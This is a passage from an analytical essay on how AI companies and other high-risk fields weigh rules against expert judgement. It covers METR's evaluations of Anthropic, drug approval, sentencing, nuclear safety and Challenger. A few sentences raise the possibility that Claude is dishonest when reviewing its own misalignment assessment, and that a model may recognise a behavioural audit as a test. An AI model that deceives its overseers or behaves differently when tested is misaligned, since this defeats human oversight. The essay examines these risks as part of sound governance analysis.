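In these three cases, METR published more freely when it had seen less. Anthropic's veto did not stop METR from publishing sharp criticism in May, but the redactions in November hid most of METR's best evidence. An evaluator with deep access learns more, but more of what it learns is secret. METR at least had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

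Payment is another difficulty. METR took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments use AI, for its work. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include financial independence, and a firm that depends on a company for a large contract has a reason to avoid upsetting it.

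METR's ties to Anthropic are weaker, but they still worry some critics. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any powers it has. When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority and a bank cannot ask them to leave.

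Gyges is right about METR's lack of power, but METR's published reviews are some evidence that it can judge independently. It told Anthropic that the evidence in its February report was inadequate and later questioned whether the company had missed its own threshold. In both reviews, however, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. An honest evaluator would agree if the risk really was low, but so would one that was reluctant to offend, and outsiders would need to see the evidence to tell which METR was.

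METR recognises some of these limits. It ran a pilot with several AI companies to assess the risks from their internal use of AI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that the companies had no right to approve the resulting report on the industry, but that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". When Anthropic announced its October arrangement, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face pointed out that access alone does little if the evaluators lack expertise or use tests that nobody else can repeat.

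### Publishing the evidence

Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the present enthusiasm for auditing AI companies is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about the loss of human control over AI are too general for anyone to verify. A company that says "the risk is low" has not committed itself to any particular observation, so an auditor has nothing definite to check. She wants evaluators to investigate the main questions about risk as scientists would, and to publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can.

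She gives three reasons. Companies could learn one another's safety methods in enough detail to copy them, which is hard for competitors to arrange privately. Scientists outside the industry could join the debate about standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone else but have less to gain from faster development. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators. If evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a careful investigation from a lazy or friendly one, and companies can choose friendly evaluators. Courts' duty to give reasons serves a similar purpose, though an appeal court can usually read the file as well.

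In its review of the February report, METR described the answer options, quoted the survey's title and explained who received follow-up messages, so readers can decide whether "minor issue" is the right description of the framing. The November assessment gives METR's conclusion about what caused the acceleration, but readers can't examine much of the evidence for it.

The strongest argument against publishing everything is that some of the evidence is dangerous to release. Details of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help other companies do the same, and faster AI research was the danger METR was assessing. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions on these grounds but conceded that they made METR's work harder to check. The same details are also commercially valuable, so the company has two reasons to hide them, and outsiders can't tell which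 one led to a given redaction. McCandlish also shares responsibility for deciding whether Anthropic's evidence is adequate.

A public authority could read the evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would protect the secrets better than publication, but Congress would need people who could interpret evidence that METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure about. Anthropic's trust could also have demanded an outside review of the August Risk Report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not.

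### Do the deciders understand the case?

Good evidence can still fail to reach the person who decides. The February survey recorded an employee's doubts as a tick in a box. The ticks were then summarised in the statement that no participant believed the model met the threshold, and this supported the finding that the risk was "very low". A chief executive who read only that finding would not know that the lowest answer had been "under 50 per cent". People at each stage relied on those before them. This is reasonable when nobody can check everything, but it also lets an early mistake reach the decision.

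Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, think this problem is getting worse. Writing a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system. Now companies work under greater time pressure, and AI can write a coherent argument that nobody at the company has thought through. (Anthropic's August report includes a review of its misalignment assessment by Claude, which may catch mistakes but should not reassure anyone who is worried about Claude's own honesty.)

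A proposed remedy is a Personal Understanding Statement, in which the decider argues for the claim "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D". The statement covers the decision, how the company has framed it, the system in its surroundings, and the argument for safety. For each of these, the decider must show that they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. They also list what they do not understand and whether it matters.

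A test of this kind for Opus 4.6 might have asked the chief executive what the survey result would have been if every participant had thought there was a 40 per cent chance that the model met the threshold. Anyone who saw that the answer was a unanimous "unlikely" would probably have asked for better evidence.

So far the method is only a proposal. Barrett and colleagues devised tests for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI to write its code, but nobody has taken them. The tests address ignorance and unthinking deference much better than they address motivated reasoning, because a chief executive could prepare for them without becoming any more willing to delay a release.

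### Is it too early for detailed rules?

Anthropic defends judgement on the grounds that nobody can yet write detailed rules for models whose abilities and dangers are still unknown. These cases support that defence considerably. Anthropic turned to its staff because its tests had stopped working, so a rule that required a certain score on them would have been useless. Cotra agrees that the science is immature. There are no settled methods for finding out whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Google DeepMind tested for two abilities it thought a dangerous model would need, but its reviewers found ways to cause severe harm that might need neither.

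But this defence applies mainly to rules about how much ability or risk is acceptable, and most of the faults in the February survey were unrelated to that. Anthropic could have offered an answer below 1 per cent, removed the phrase about what it did not expect to see, sent the same follow-up questions to all 16 people and published their answers from before and after the follow-up, all without knowing how dangerous Opus 4.6 was. It could write these requirements into its policy now, and they would not go out of date when the next model saturated another test.

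## What do studies find when rules are compared with experts?

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a clinician or a formula makes better predictions from the same facts about a patient. He distinguished collecting the facts, which may take an interview or a trained observer, from combining them into a prediction. A clinician combines them by judgement, whereas a formula gives the same answer whoever applies it. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two methods, and the formulas did at least as well in almost all of them.

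*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, published by William Grove and colleagues in 2000, pooled 136 studies that compared formulas with human judgement in predicting human health or behaviour. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on how the researchers analysed the results, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and people in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Experienced clinicians had no clear advantage over inexperienced ones, and clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when they also had material from interviews.

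When a formula and an expert predict equally well, advocates of formulas count the result as a win for the formula, because it costs less than the expert. That makes sense for a hospital with thousands of similar predictions to make. But the saving matters little to an AI company that makes a few release decisions a year, since the experts' fees are tiny compared with the possible harm.

### Why crude formulas do well

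Researchers usually choose a formula's weights by fitting them to past cases. Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that this is often unnecessary. He tried to predict how teachers at the University of Oregon rated graduate students a few years after admission, using each student's entrance test, earlier grades and undergraduate college. Putting these three facts on a common scale and adding them up predicted the ratings better than either the admissions committee's judgement or a formula with fitted weights.

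The table gives the correlations between prediction and outcome in this study and three others. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. The researchers tested the fitted formulas on cases they had not used to fit them.

| Who predicted what | People | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 clinical psychologists, whether patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
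| 80 Illinois graduate students, other students' grades | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 41 Oregon graduate students, the same grades | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon admissions committee, later ratings by teachers | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Two of these groups were students, not experts, and the committee's figure is based on only 23 cases. But the psychologists were making a diagnosis in their own field, and only 5 of the 29 did better than equal weights.

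Equal weights work because the exact weights matter less than most people expect. If two facts are unrelated, a formula that counts the first double and one that counts the second double still give results with a correlation of 0.80. Choosing the right facts and knowing whether each makes the outcome more or less likely matter much more, and Dawes relied on experts for both.

Experts are much worse at combining what they notice than at noticing it. In one study that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features, and then rated the overall severity of each case. These ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the recorded features did. Outside biologists who read a model's answers might likewise be more reliable when they mark each answer than when they rate the model as a whole.

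### Noise

People also give different answers to the same question. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call this unwanted variation "noise", as when two judges in one courthouse give different sentences for the same crime.

Kahneman became interested in noise while working with an insurance company. As he recalls in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), the company wrote realistic cases about insuring financial firms against fraud, and about 50 people priced each one. To measure the noise, he divided the difference between two underwriters' prices by the average of the two (underwriters are the specialists who set premiums). For example, prices of $9,500 and $16,700 differ by $7,200, which is 55 per cent of their average, $13,100.

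That was also the median result for the company's underwriters, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. The median for the staff who decide how much to pay on claims was 43 per cent. When Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected, the median answer was 10 per cent. The mistakes do not cancel out, because the company may lose money if a policy's price is too low and lose the customer if it is too high.

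Noise helps to explain how a crude formula can do better than a knowledgeable expert. If bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, then

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the true probability of some harm is 10 per cent. If half the experts say 4 per cent and half say 16 per cent, they are right on average (zero bias) but have 6 points of noise, so their mean squared error is 36. A formula that always gives 13 per cent has a bias of 3 points and no noise, so its mean squared error is 9.

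The average of a large group of these experts would be better still, at about 10 per cent. But averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. Asking more experts will not help if they all work for the same company and underestimate the risk for the same reason, as might have happened in Anthropic's survey of 16 staff.

The insurer usually had only one person price each case, so it could not see its noise until several people priced the same one. AI companies are in the same position, because only one group decides on each model. They could find out how noisy their decisions are by giving the same safety case to several reviewers who don't confer. The six outsiders who examined Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming published a joint review, so it doesn't show how far they would have agreed working separately.

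### Sentencing with and without binding rules

American federal courts moved from judgement to rules in sentencing and then partly back, which lets researchers compare the two. Before the late 1980s, federal judges could choose sentences from a very wide range. A 1974 study found that a defendant who got three years from one judge could have got twenty from another. Congress responded by creating a commission to write guidelines, which set a range for each kind of crime and offender. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Booker* (2005) that binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, and made them advisory.

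The binding sentencing guidelines reduced noise moderately. A draft of *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2013) cites a study of 25 cities in which the expected difference between two judges fell from 17 per cent of the sentence (4.9 months) to 11 per cent (3.9 months).

Yang then examined what happened after the 2005 ruling, using courts that assign cases to judges at random, so each judge in a courthouse should get a similar mix of defendants. In the draft, a defendant whose judge was one standard deviation harsher than average served an extra 2.6 months before the ruling. The figure rose to 5.3 months after further rulings in 2007 gave judges still more freedom. The published article, Yang (2014), covers almost 400,000 defendants and also reports that the differences doubled. The differences kept growing for years afterwards. The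 U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) compared judges within 30 cities and found that the average gap between the harshest and the most lenient rose from 18.2 to 27.6 points on its scale over thirteen years.

These figures measure consistency, not accuracy. If the guidelines recommend too long a sentence for some crime, all the judges who follow them will give sentences that are too long. Rules can also move discretion to someone else. Yang found that prosecutors seemed to decide whether to charge crimes with mandatory minimum sentences partly according to which judge had the case. In a 2010 survey of judges, 75 per cent thought the advisory system served the purposes of sentencing best, and 3 per cent preferred the earlier binding one.

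### Bail decisions and an algorithm

Bail decisions are a better test of accuracy, because the judge has to predict something that can be checked, which in New York is whether the defendant will return to court. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on the city's records and compared it with the judges (*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, 2018).

Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers used differences in leniency between judges who had similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The algorithm picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90, and the researchers treat those ten as jailed. They know what the other 80 did, so they can compare them with the 80 the strict judge released.

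The study estimated that the algorithm could reduce missed court dates by up to about 25 per cent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to about 42 per cent without more missed court dates. The judges made mistakes even in the most obvious cases. They released almost half of the riskiest 1 per cent of defendants, and more than half of those released failed to return to court.

A judge might release a risky defendant for a good reason that the algorithm ignores, such as sick children at home. The economist Ashesh Rambachan tested whether such differences in aims could explain judges' decisions. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, he analysed 758,027 decisions from New York and found that at least 32 per cent of judges made choices inconsistent with maximising expected utility. Roughly, if these judges were predicting accurately, no stable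 trade-off between jailing people and risking misconduct could explain their choices. The test could not rule out that the other judges predicted well, but it does not show that they did.

### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the best-known example of when to ignore a formula. Suppose a formula predicts with 90 per cent confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data, but anyone can see that he will probably stay at home. The software fault that cut off half of a model's answers in the biology test is a similar case.

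Letting people override formulas would always help if they did so only for reasons as good as this. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large American city who see an algorithm's recommendation and can overrule it. It compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge didn't look worse just for being stricter or more lenient.

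On average, judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct before trial by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent would have done no worse by choosing at random which recommendations to override. These weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. They also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

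The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm and seem to have made good use of information it lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

A court would also have had trouble picking out the better judges in advance. They had about as many years on the bench as the others, though fewer had worked in law enforcement. The researchers could identify them because each judge had decided many cases and the outcomes were on record. An AI company has no comparable record for the people who decide on its releases.

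### When can intuition be trusted?

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied firefighters and nurses, thought much more highly of expert intuition than Kahneman did. The two explored their disagreement in a 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, and agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available signs to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions, since people can feel just as sure when neither holds.

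Feedback also mattered in an experiment on predicting reoffending. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated an earlier study in which ordinary people had predicted reoffending about as well as an algorithm. They got the same result under similar conditions, but algorithms did better than people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants were not told after each answer whether they had been right. Few judges or parole boards get such quick feedback.

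Catastrophic AI risk meets neither condition well. New models differ from old ones in ways that matter, and attackers change their methods, so signs that were reliable last year may no longer be. Catastrophes are also too rare to learn from. If a committee releases a model and nothing terrible happens, the model may have been safe or the committee may have been lucky.

Some of the work that goes into a release decision offers much better practice. A red-teamer who tries to get past a model's refusals knows within minutes whether it worked, and may try hundreds of times in a month. Someone who forecasts test scores can check the forecast when the next model comes out. Their intuitions about whether a safeguard will hold, or how fast scores will rise, may be very valuable. But Kahneman and Klein warn that professionals are often skilled at only part of their work and don't notice where their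 skill ends. A skilled red-teamer may have no special insight into how many criminals would use the same trick, or how much damage they would do.

### Experts who estimate AI risk from test results

Researchers who try to quantify AI risk have still relied on experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes experts' estimates as an intermediate step, because nobody has a formula for calculating harm directly from a model's abilities.

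An early study shows how much risk estimates depend on the choice of experts. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity specialists to imagine a criminal group that has a 25 per cent chance of creating and installing working malware without AI. For each of five hacking puzzles, from easy to hard, the specialists estimated the group's chance of success with an AI model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder. They worked in two separate panels and revised their first estimates after discussion.

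For the easiest puzzle, everyone's final answer was between 25 and 30 per cent. For the hardest, which had taken the fastest human team five and a half hours, the three remaining members of one group said 70, 70 and 75 per cent, while both remaining members of the other group said 38 per cent. The first group thought the AI would add more than three times as much to the criminals' chances as the second group did.

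Each group had a reasonable argument. The first thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve such a hard puzzle would help them greatly. The second thought that real attacks are messier than puzzles, so a model's success at puzzles is weak evidence of how it would do in an attack. Discussion had brought each group close to agreement, so a company that consulted only one would have seen a consensus and not known that equally qualified people disagreed.

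The size of the gap is very uncertain because only five people's answers remained for the hardest puzzle after the researchers excluded two others for misreading the question. But the cause of the gap was clear, and more puzzles would not have removed it. Murray and colleagues recommend tests closer to the real task, such as trials that measure how much a model helps people carry out the steps of an attack.

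A larger exercise followed in December, in which nine specialists estimated how AI would affect ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*). The specialists disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This may be partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the AI's assumed ability increased.

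The researchers also checked whether people whose estimates were far from the group's average reported more uncertainty. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 for one specialist to 0.8 for another, so some outliers were as confident as anyone else. Nobody could check who was right, because the attacks were hypothetical. The researchers advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

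The study also tried replacing the specialists with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering as five different experts. Its probabilities were within 6 per cent of the specialists' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. The five simulated experts agreed with one another more than the specialists did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because all five came from the same model and could share its mistakes.

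### Could anyone fit a formula for catastrophe?

Dawes notes that a formula with fitted weights needs 15 to 20 past cases for each fact it uses before it does better than one with equal weights. A formula with six facts, such as a biology score and a measure of how well the safeguards hold, would need 90 to 120 releases with known outcomes. The outcomes would also have to differ, because if none of the releases led to a catastrophe, no choice of weights could separate the dangerous models from the safe ones.

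If 100 similar releases have caused no catastrophe, the risk per release could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the risk is below 0.1 per cent, the limit in the earlier calculation, would take about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe. Long before then, the newest models would have little in common with the first ones, so the early releases would be weak evidence of their safety.

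Companies could fit a formula to data on smaller and more frequent harms, such as petty criminals successfully misusing a model. This would help manage those harms, but the data could not settle whether the signs it uses also predict a catastrophe, so someone would have to judge that.

Dawes suggests equal weights when nobody can measure the outcome. He gives the example of the Denver police, who wanted a new type of bullet in 1974 and met fierce opposition. Two researchers asked the policymakers what the bullet should achieve, then had ballistics experts rate each bullet on those aims. The policymakers could not agree on how much each aim mattered, so the researchers weighted the aims equally. They found a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker than the old one and less likely to cause serious injury, and the city council accepted it.

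An AI company could add up its evidence in the same way, as long as it knows whether each item counts for or against release. This is easy to tell for a biology score, since more skill means more danger, but harder for a behavioural audit that the model may have recognised as a test.

Denver also had an easier question to answer than a release committee does, because the city only had to pick the best bullet from a list. Dawes defends simple formulas mainly for choices like this, where people rank options. A release committee might learn from adding up test results that a new model is more dangerous than the last one. To decide whether the model is too dangerous to release, the committee would still have to choose a cut-off, with no past catastrophes to guide it.

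## How do drug approval and safety engineering combine the two?

Drug regulators have been choosing cut-offs like this for more than sixty years. Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works. Congress added this requirement in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative sold widely in Europe, caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. Until then, companies only had to show that a drug was safe.

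The law requires "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". It doesn't specify how many, but FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2019) explains that the agency has generally interpreted the plural to mean at least two trials, "each convincing on its own".

### Why two trials?

A typical trial randomly assigns patients to the drug or a placebo. It usually counts as a success if a useless drug would produce a result that good by luck no more than 2.5 per cent of the time. Out of 1,600 useless drugs, about 40 would pass one trial and about one would pass two, since 0.025 × 0.025 = 1/1,600.

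Doctors and patients care more about how many approved drugs are useless, which also depends on how many of the drugs tested actually work. The table assumes that companies test 1,000 drugs and that each trial has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a drug that works:

| Drugs that work | Trials required | Working drugs approved | Useless drugs approved | Useless share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
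| 100 | One | 90 | 22.5 | 20% |
| 100 | Two | 81 | 0.6 | 0.7% |
| 500 | One | 450 | 12.5 | 2.7% |
| 500 | Two | 405 | 0.3 | under 0.1% |

A second trial prevents many wrong approvals if few of the drugs work, but far fewer if half of them work, and in that case it also keeps 45 working drugs off the market.

These figures hold only if chance is the only source of error. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a revised draft of the 2019 document, warns that two identical trials can share a design flaw. Two trials with different designs are more persuasive because a flaw in one is less likely to affect the other. A rule that only counts trials, as the two-witness rule counted witnesses, treats both pairs the same.

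Much of the decision also depends on expert judgement. The agency's reviewers decide whether a trial was sound and whether the effect is large enough to matter to patients. They can refuse a drug that has passed two trials if its risks outweigh its benefits, so the two-trial rule can block approval but doesn't guarantee it. A company that lacks a second trial can usually run one.

### Aducanumab and the exceptions

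In 1997 Congress allowed the FDA to accept one trial together with "confirmatory evidence", such as results from a related disease. A Yale study, reported by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, found that two main trials supported 80.6 per cent of the drugs approved in 1995–97 but only 52.8 per cent of those approved in 2015–17. Robert Kaplan of Stanford found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) that from 2017 approvals most often relied on a single study.

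The best-known dispute over an exception concerned aducanumab, an antibody for Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, ran two large trials with the same design and stopped both in March 2019, when an early analysis predicted failure. The full data later showed that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22 per cent more slowly than those on a placebo, while the other trial showed no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes.

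The second trial had served its purpose by showing that the good result might have been luck, but in June 2021 the FDA approved the drug by a different route. Accelerated approval allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market if it improves a measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients, and the company must then confirm the benefit in a later trial. Aducanumab clearly removed amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brain that many researchers think contribute to Alzheimer's. The FDA's advisers had not voted on whether plaque removal was enough to predict a benefit, because the agency had told them it was not using plaques for that purpose. Three of the advisers resigned after the approval.

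The FDA's judgement about plaques may have been defensible, because in 2022 a similar antibody, lecanemab, removed plaques and modestly slowed patients' decline in a large trial. But the agency relied on a new argument after its advisers had rejected the old one, and did not ask them about the new one. About a third of patients on the high dose of aducanumab had developed brain swelling, usually without symptoms, and nobody had established that the drug slowed their decline. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, largely refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024.

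### One trial as the default

In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, and a senior official, Vinay Prasad, announced that the agency would require one trial plus confirmatory evidence by default, rather than as an exception. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) argue that two trials made sense when companies tested substances without knowing how they worked. Developers now understand a drug's mechanism much better and can often measure its effects in the body before a large trial begins. A trial may cost $30 million to $150 million and take years. Prasad and Makary add that a second trial can't make up for comparing the drug with an outdated treatment or choosing statistical methods after seeing the results.

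The June draft gives companies two ways to rely on one trial. They can combine a sound trial with strong confirmatory evidence, which will normally come from other well-controlled trials, such as one of the same drug in a closely related disease. Or they can run a single "highly persuasive" trial and support it with evidence from early research. Such a trial should normally measure an outcome as serious as death or irreversible harm, include a broad range of patients, lose track of few of them and give consistent results across groups. The agency may still recommend a second trial, for example if the first left out age groups that will use the drug.

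The 2.5 per cent standard has also become more flexible. The FDA may demand a stricter one if there was little reason beforehand to expect the drug to work, and may accept a looser one for a deadly disease with no good treatment. The table supports using a stricter standard for drugs that are unlikely to work. If half the drugs tested work, one in every 37 approved under the 2.5 per cent standard is useless, but if only a tenth work, one in five is.

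Whether one trial is enough therefore depends on the confirmatory evidence. With the figures in the table, a second success is 36 times as likely for a drug that works as for one that doesn't (0.9/0.025). Other evidence can fully replace the second trial only if it distinguishes drugs that work from those that don't about as well. Good trials in a closely related disease might, but a plausible mechanism alone probably would not, because many drugs with plausible mechanisms fail in patient trials.

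A second trial also protects against blunders. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* assumes a 4 per cent chance that a supply failure or similar mistake will ruin any given trial. The chance of having no usable trial is then 4 per cent with one trial and 0.16 per cent with two independent trials.

As of early December 2026 the guidance is still a draft and the law has not changed. Both officials have left their posts. BioSpace's *It's Official* reported that the new policy had pushed out at least one high-ranking colleague. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former FDA leaders criticised how the agency had developed and announced the policy. European regulators have accepted single trials since 2001, but only "exceptionally compelling" ones. In September their leaders argued against making one trial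 a rigid default.

Exceptions exist in both directions, but the default still matters because it affects who has to justify them. Under the old practice, a company with one trial had to explain why it should not run another. *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, suggests that the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial.

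### Nuclear safety: two limits and a duty

British nuclear regulation uses numbers differently, by setting limits on the risk itself. In *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, first published in 1988, the Health and Safety Executive divided risks into three zones. For a member of the public, they are:

| Chance of death per year | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
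| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Keep it there, usually without further measures |

For workers, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000, because they benefit from the job and have some choice about taking it. The Executive later proposed a separate limit for large accidents. The risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people would be intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeded 1 in 5,000 a year.

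The test for what is "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 court case about a miner killed by a rockfall. An employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance a year of dying because of it. A new cooling system that halved the risk would prevent 0.01 deaths a year, or 0.3 over thirty years. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £600,000. The operator should probably install the system if it costs £1 million, which is less than twice the benefit, but could refuse if it costs £20 million, which is 33 times the benefit.

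The upper limit stops an operator from defending a very dangerous plant by pointing to the value of its electricity. Below that limit, the operator must keep reducing risk, whereas an operator who only had to pass a test would have no reason to improve after passing it. But somebody still has to judge what counts as "gross". Regulators suggested to a public inquiry in the 1980s that costs could be from two to ten times the benefit, with the higher figure for the greater risks.

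The scheme also relies on risk estimates, which can omit anything the engineers didn't foresee. Nuclear engineers at least know how their pumps and valves work and have decades of records of how often those parts fail.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls its approach "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based" because calculated risk is only one factor it considers. Under guidance from 1998, it regards a change to a plant as very small if it adds less than 1 in 1,000,000 a year to the chance of damage to the reactor core. It will not normally consider a change that adds more than 1 in 100,000 a year. The plant must also keep several independent layers of defence and adequate safety margins, however low the calculated risk.

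This approach failed at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In autumn 2001 the Commission's staff drafted an order to shut it down by the end of the year for an inspection, because similar reactors had developed cracks. The owner asked for more time, and the Commission let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold back the pressure.

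The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that the Commission had used guidance meant for a different kind of decision and had poorly documented how it did so. The Commission's risk estimate was too low, but it was still above the level the Commission generally accepted. A binding limit at that level would therefore have closed the plant despite the faulty estimate. The Commission's inspector general found that a wish to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision.

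### Challenger: who had to prove what

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The morning was unusually cold, and rubber seals in one of the booster rockets had failed to hold back hot gas. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch with the seals colder than 53°F (12°C). That was the lowest seal temperature at any earlier launch, and the forecast was far below it.

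NASA managers objected, and one of them, Lawrence Mulloy, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion the night before a launch. He asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's team then went off the line to talk privately. A senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers reversed the recommendation over the engineers' objections.

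Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the accident that he and his colleagues had been expected to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Normally a contractor had to show that its equipment was ready to fly. Nobody knew how the seals would behave in flight at such a low temperature, which would ordinarily have been a reason to wait. But NASA had reversed the burden of proof, so it treated the lack of proof that the launch was unsafe as a reason to go ahead.

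The engineers had also presented their evidence badly, by leaving out the flights without damage. Among the flights with damage, there was no obvious link to temperature, because hot gas had leaked past the seals on the coldest flight but also on one at 75°F. The commission found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, there was only about a 1 in 300 chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage. A fixed requirement to show the results of every flight would have made the engineers' case much stronger.

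NASA had formally listed the joint since 1982 as a part with no reliable backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In 1985 it imposed a formal constraint that barred any shuttle from flying until someone resolved the problem or waived the constraint. Mulloy waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's. Managers had to record a decision each time, but after several safe landings the waiver had become routine.

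The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures. Over several years they had come to treat damaged seals as normal, because each damaged flight returned safely. NASA also expected engineers to support their claims with numbers, so managers gave little weight to the large amount of black soot Boisjoly had seen between the seals on the coldest flight. If Vaughan is right, the accident was a failure of the managers' judgement as well as of the rules, although the engineers' judgement was sound.

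### Nimrod: a safety case that nobody used

A safety case should prevent the reversal that happened before Challenger, because the operator has to argue that the system is safe. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Regulators set goals and let operators choose how to meet them, since detailed rules might lag behind the technology. Other British industries adopted the method after their own disasters, including offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion in 1988.

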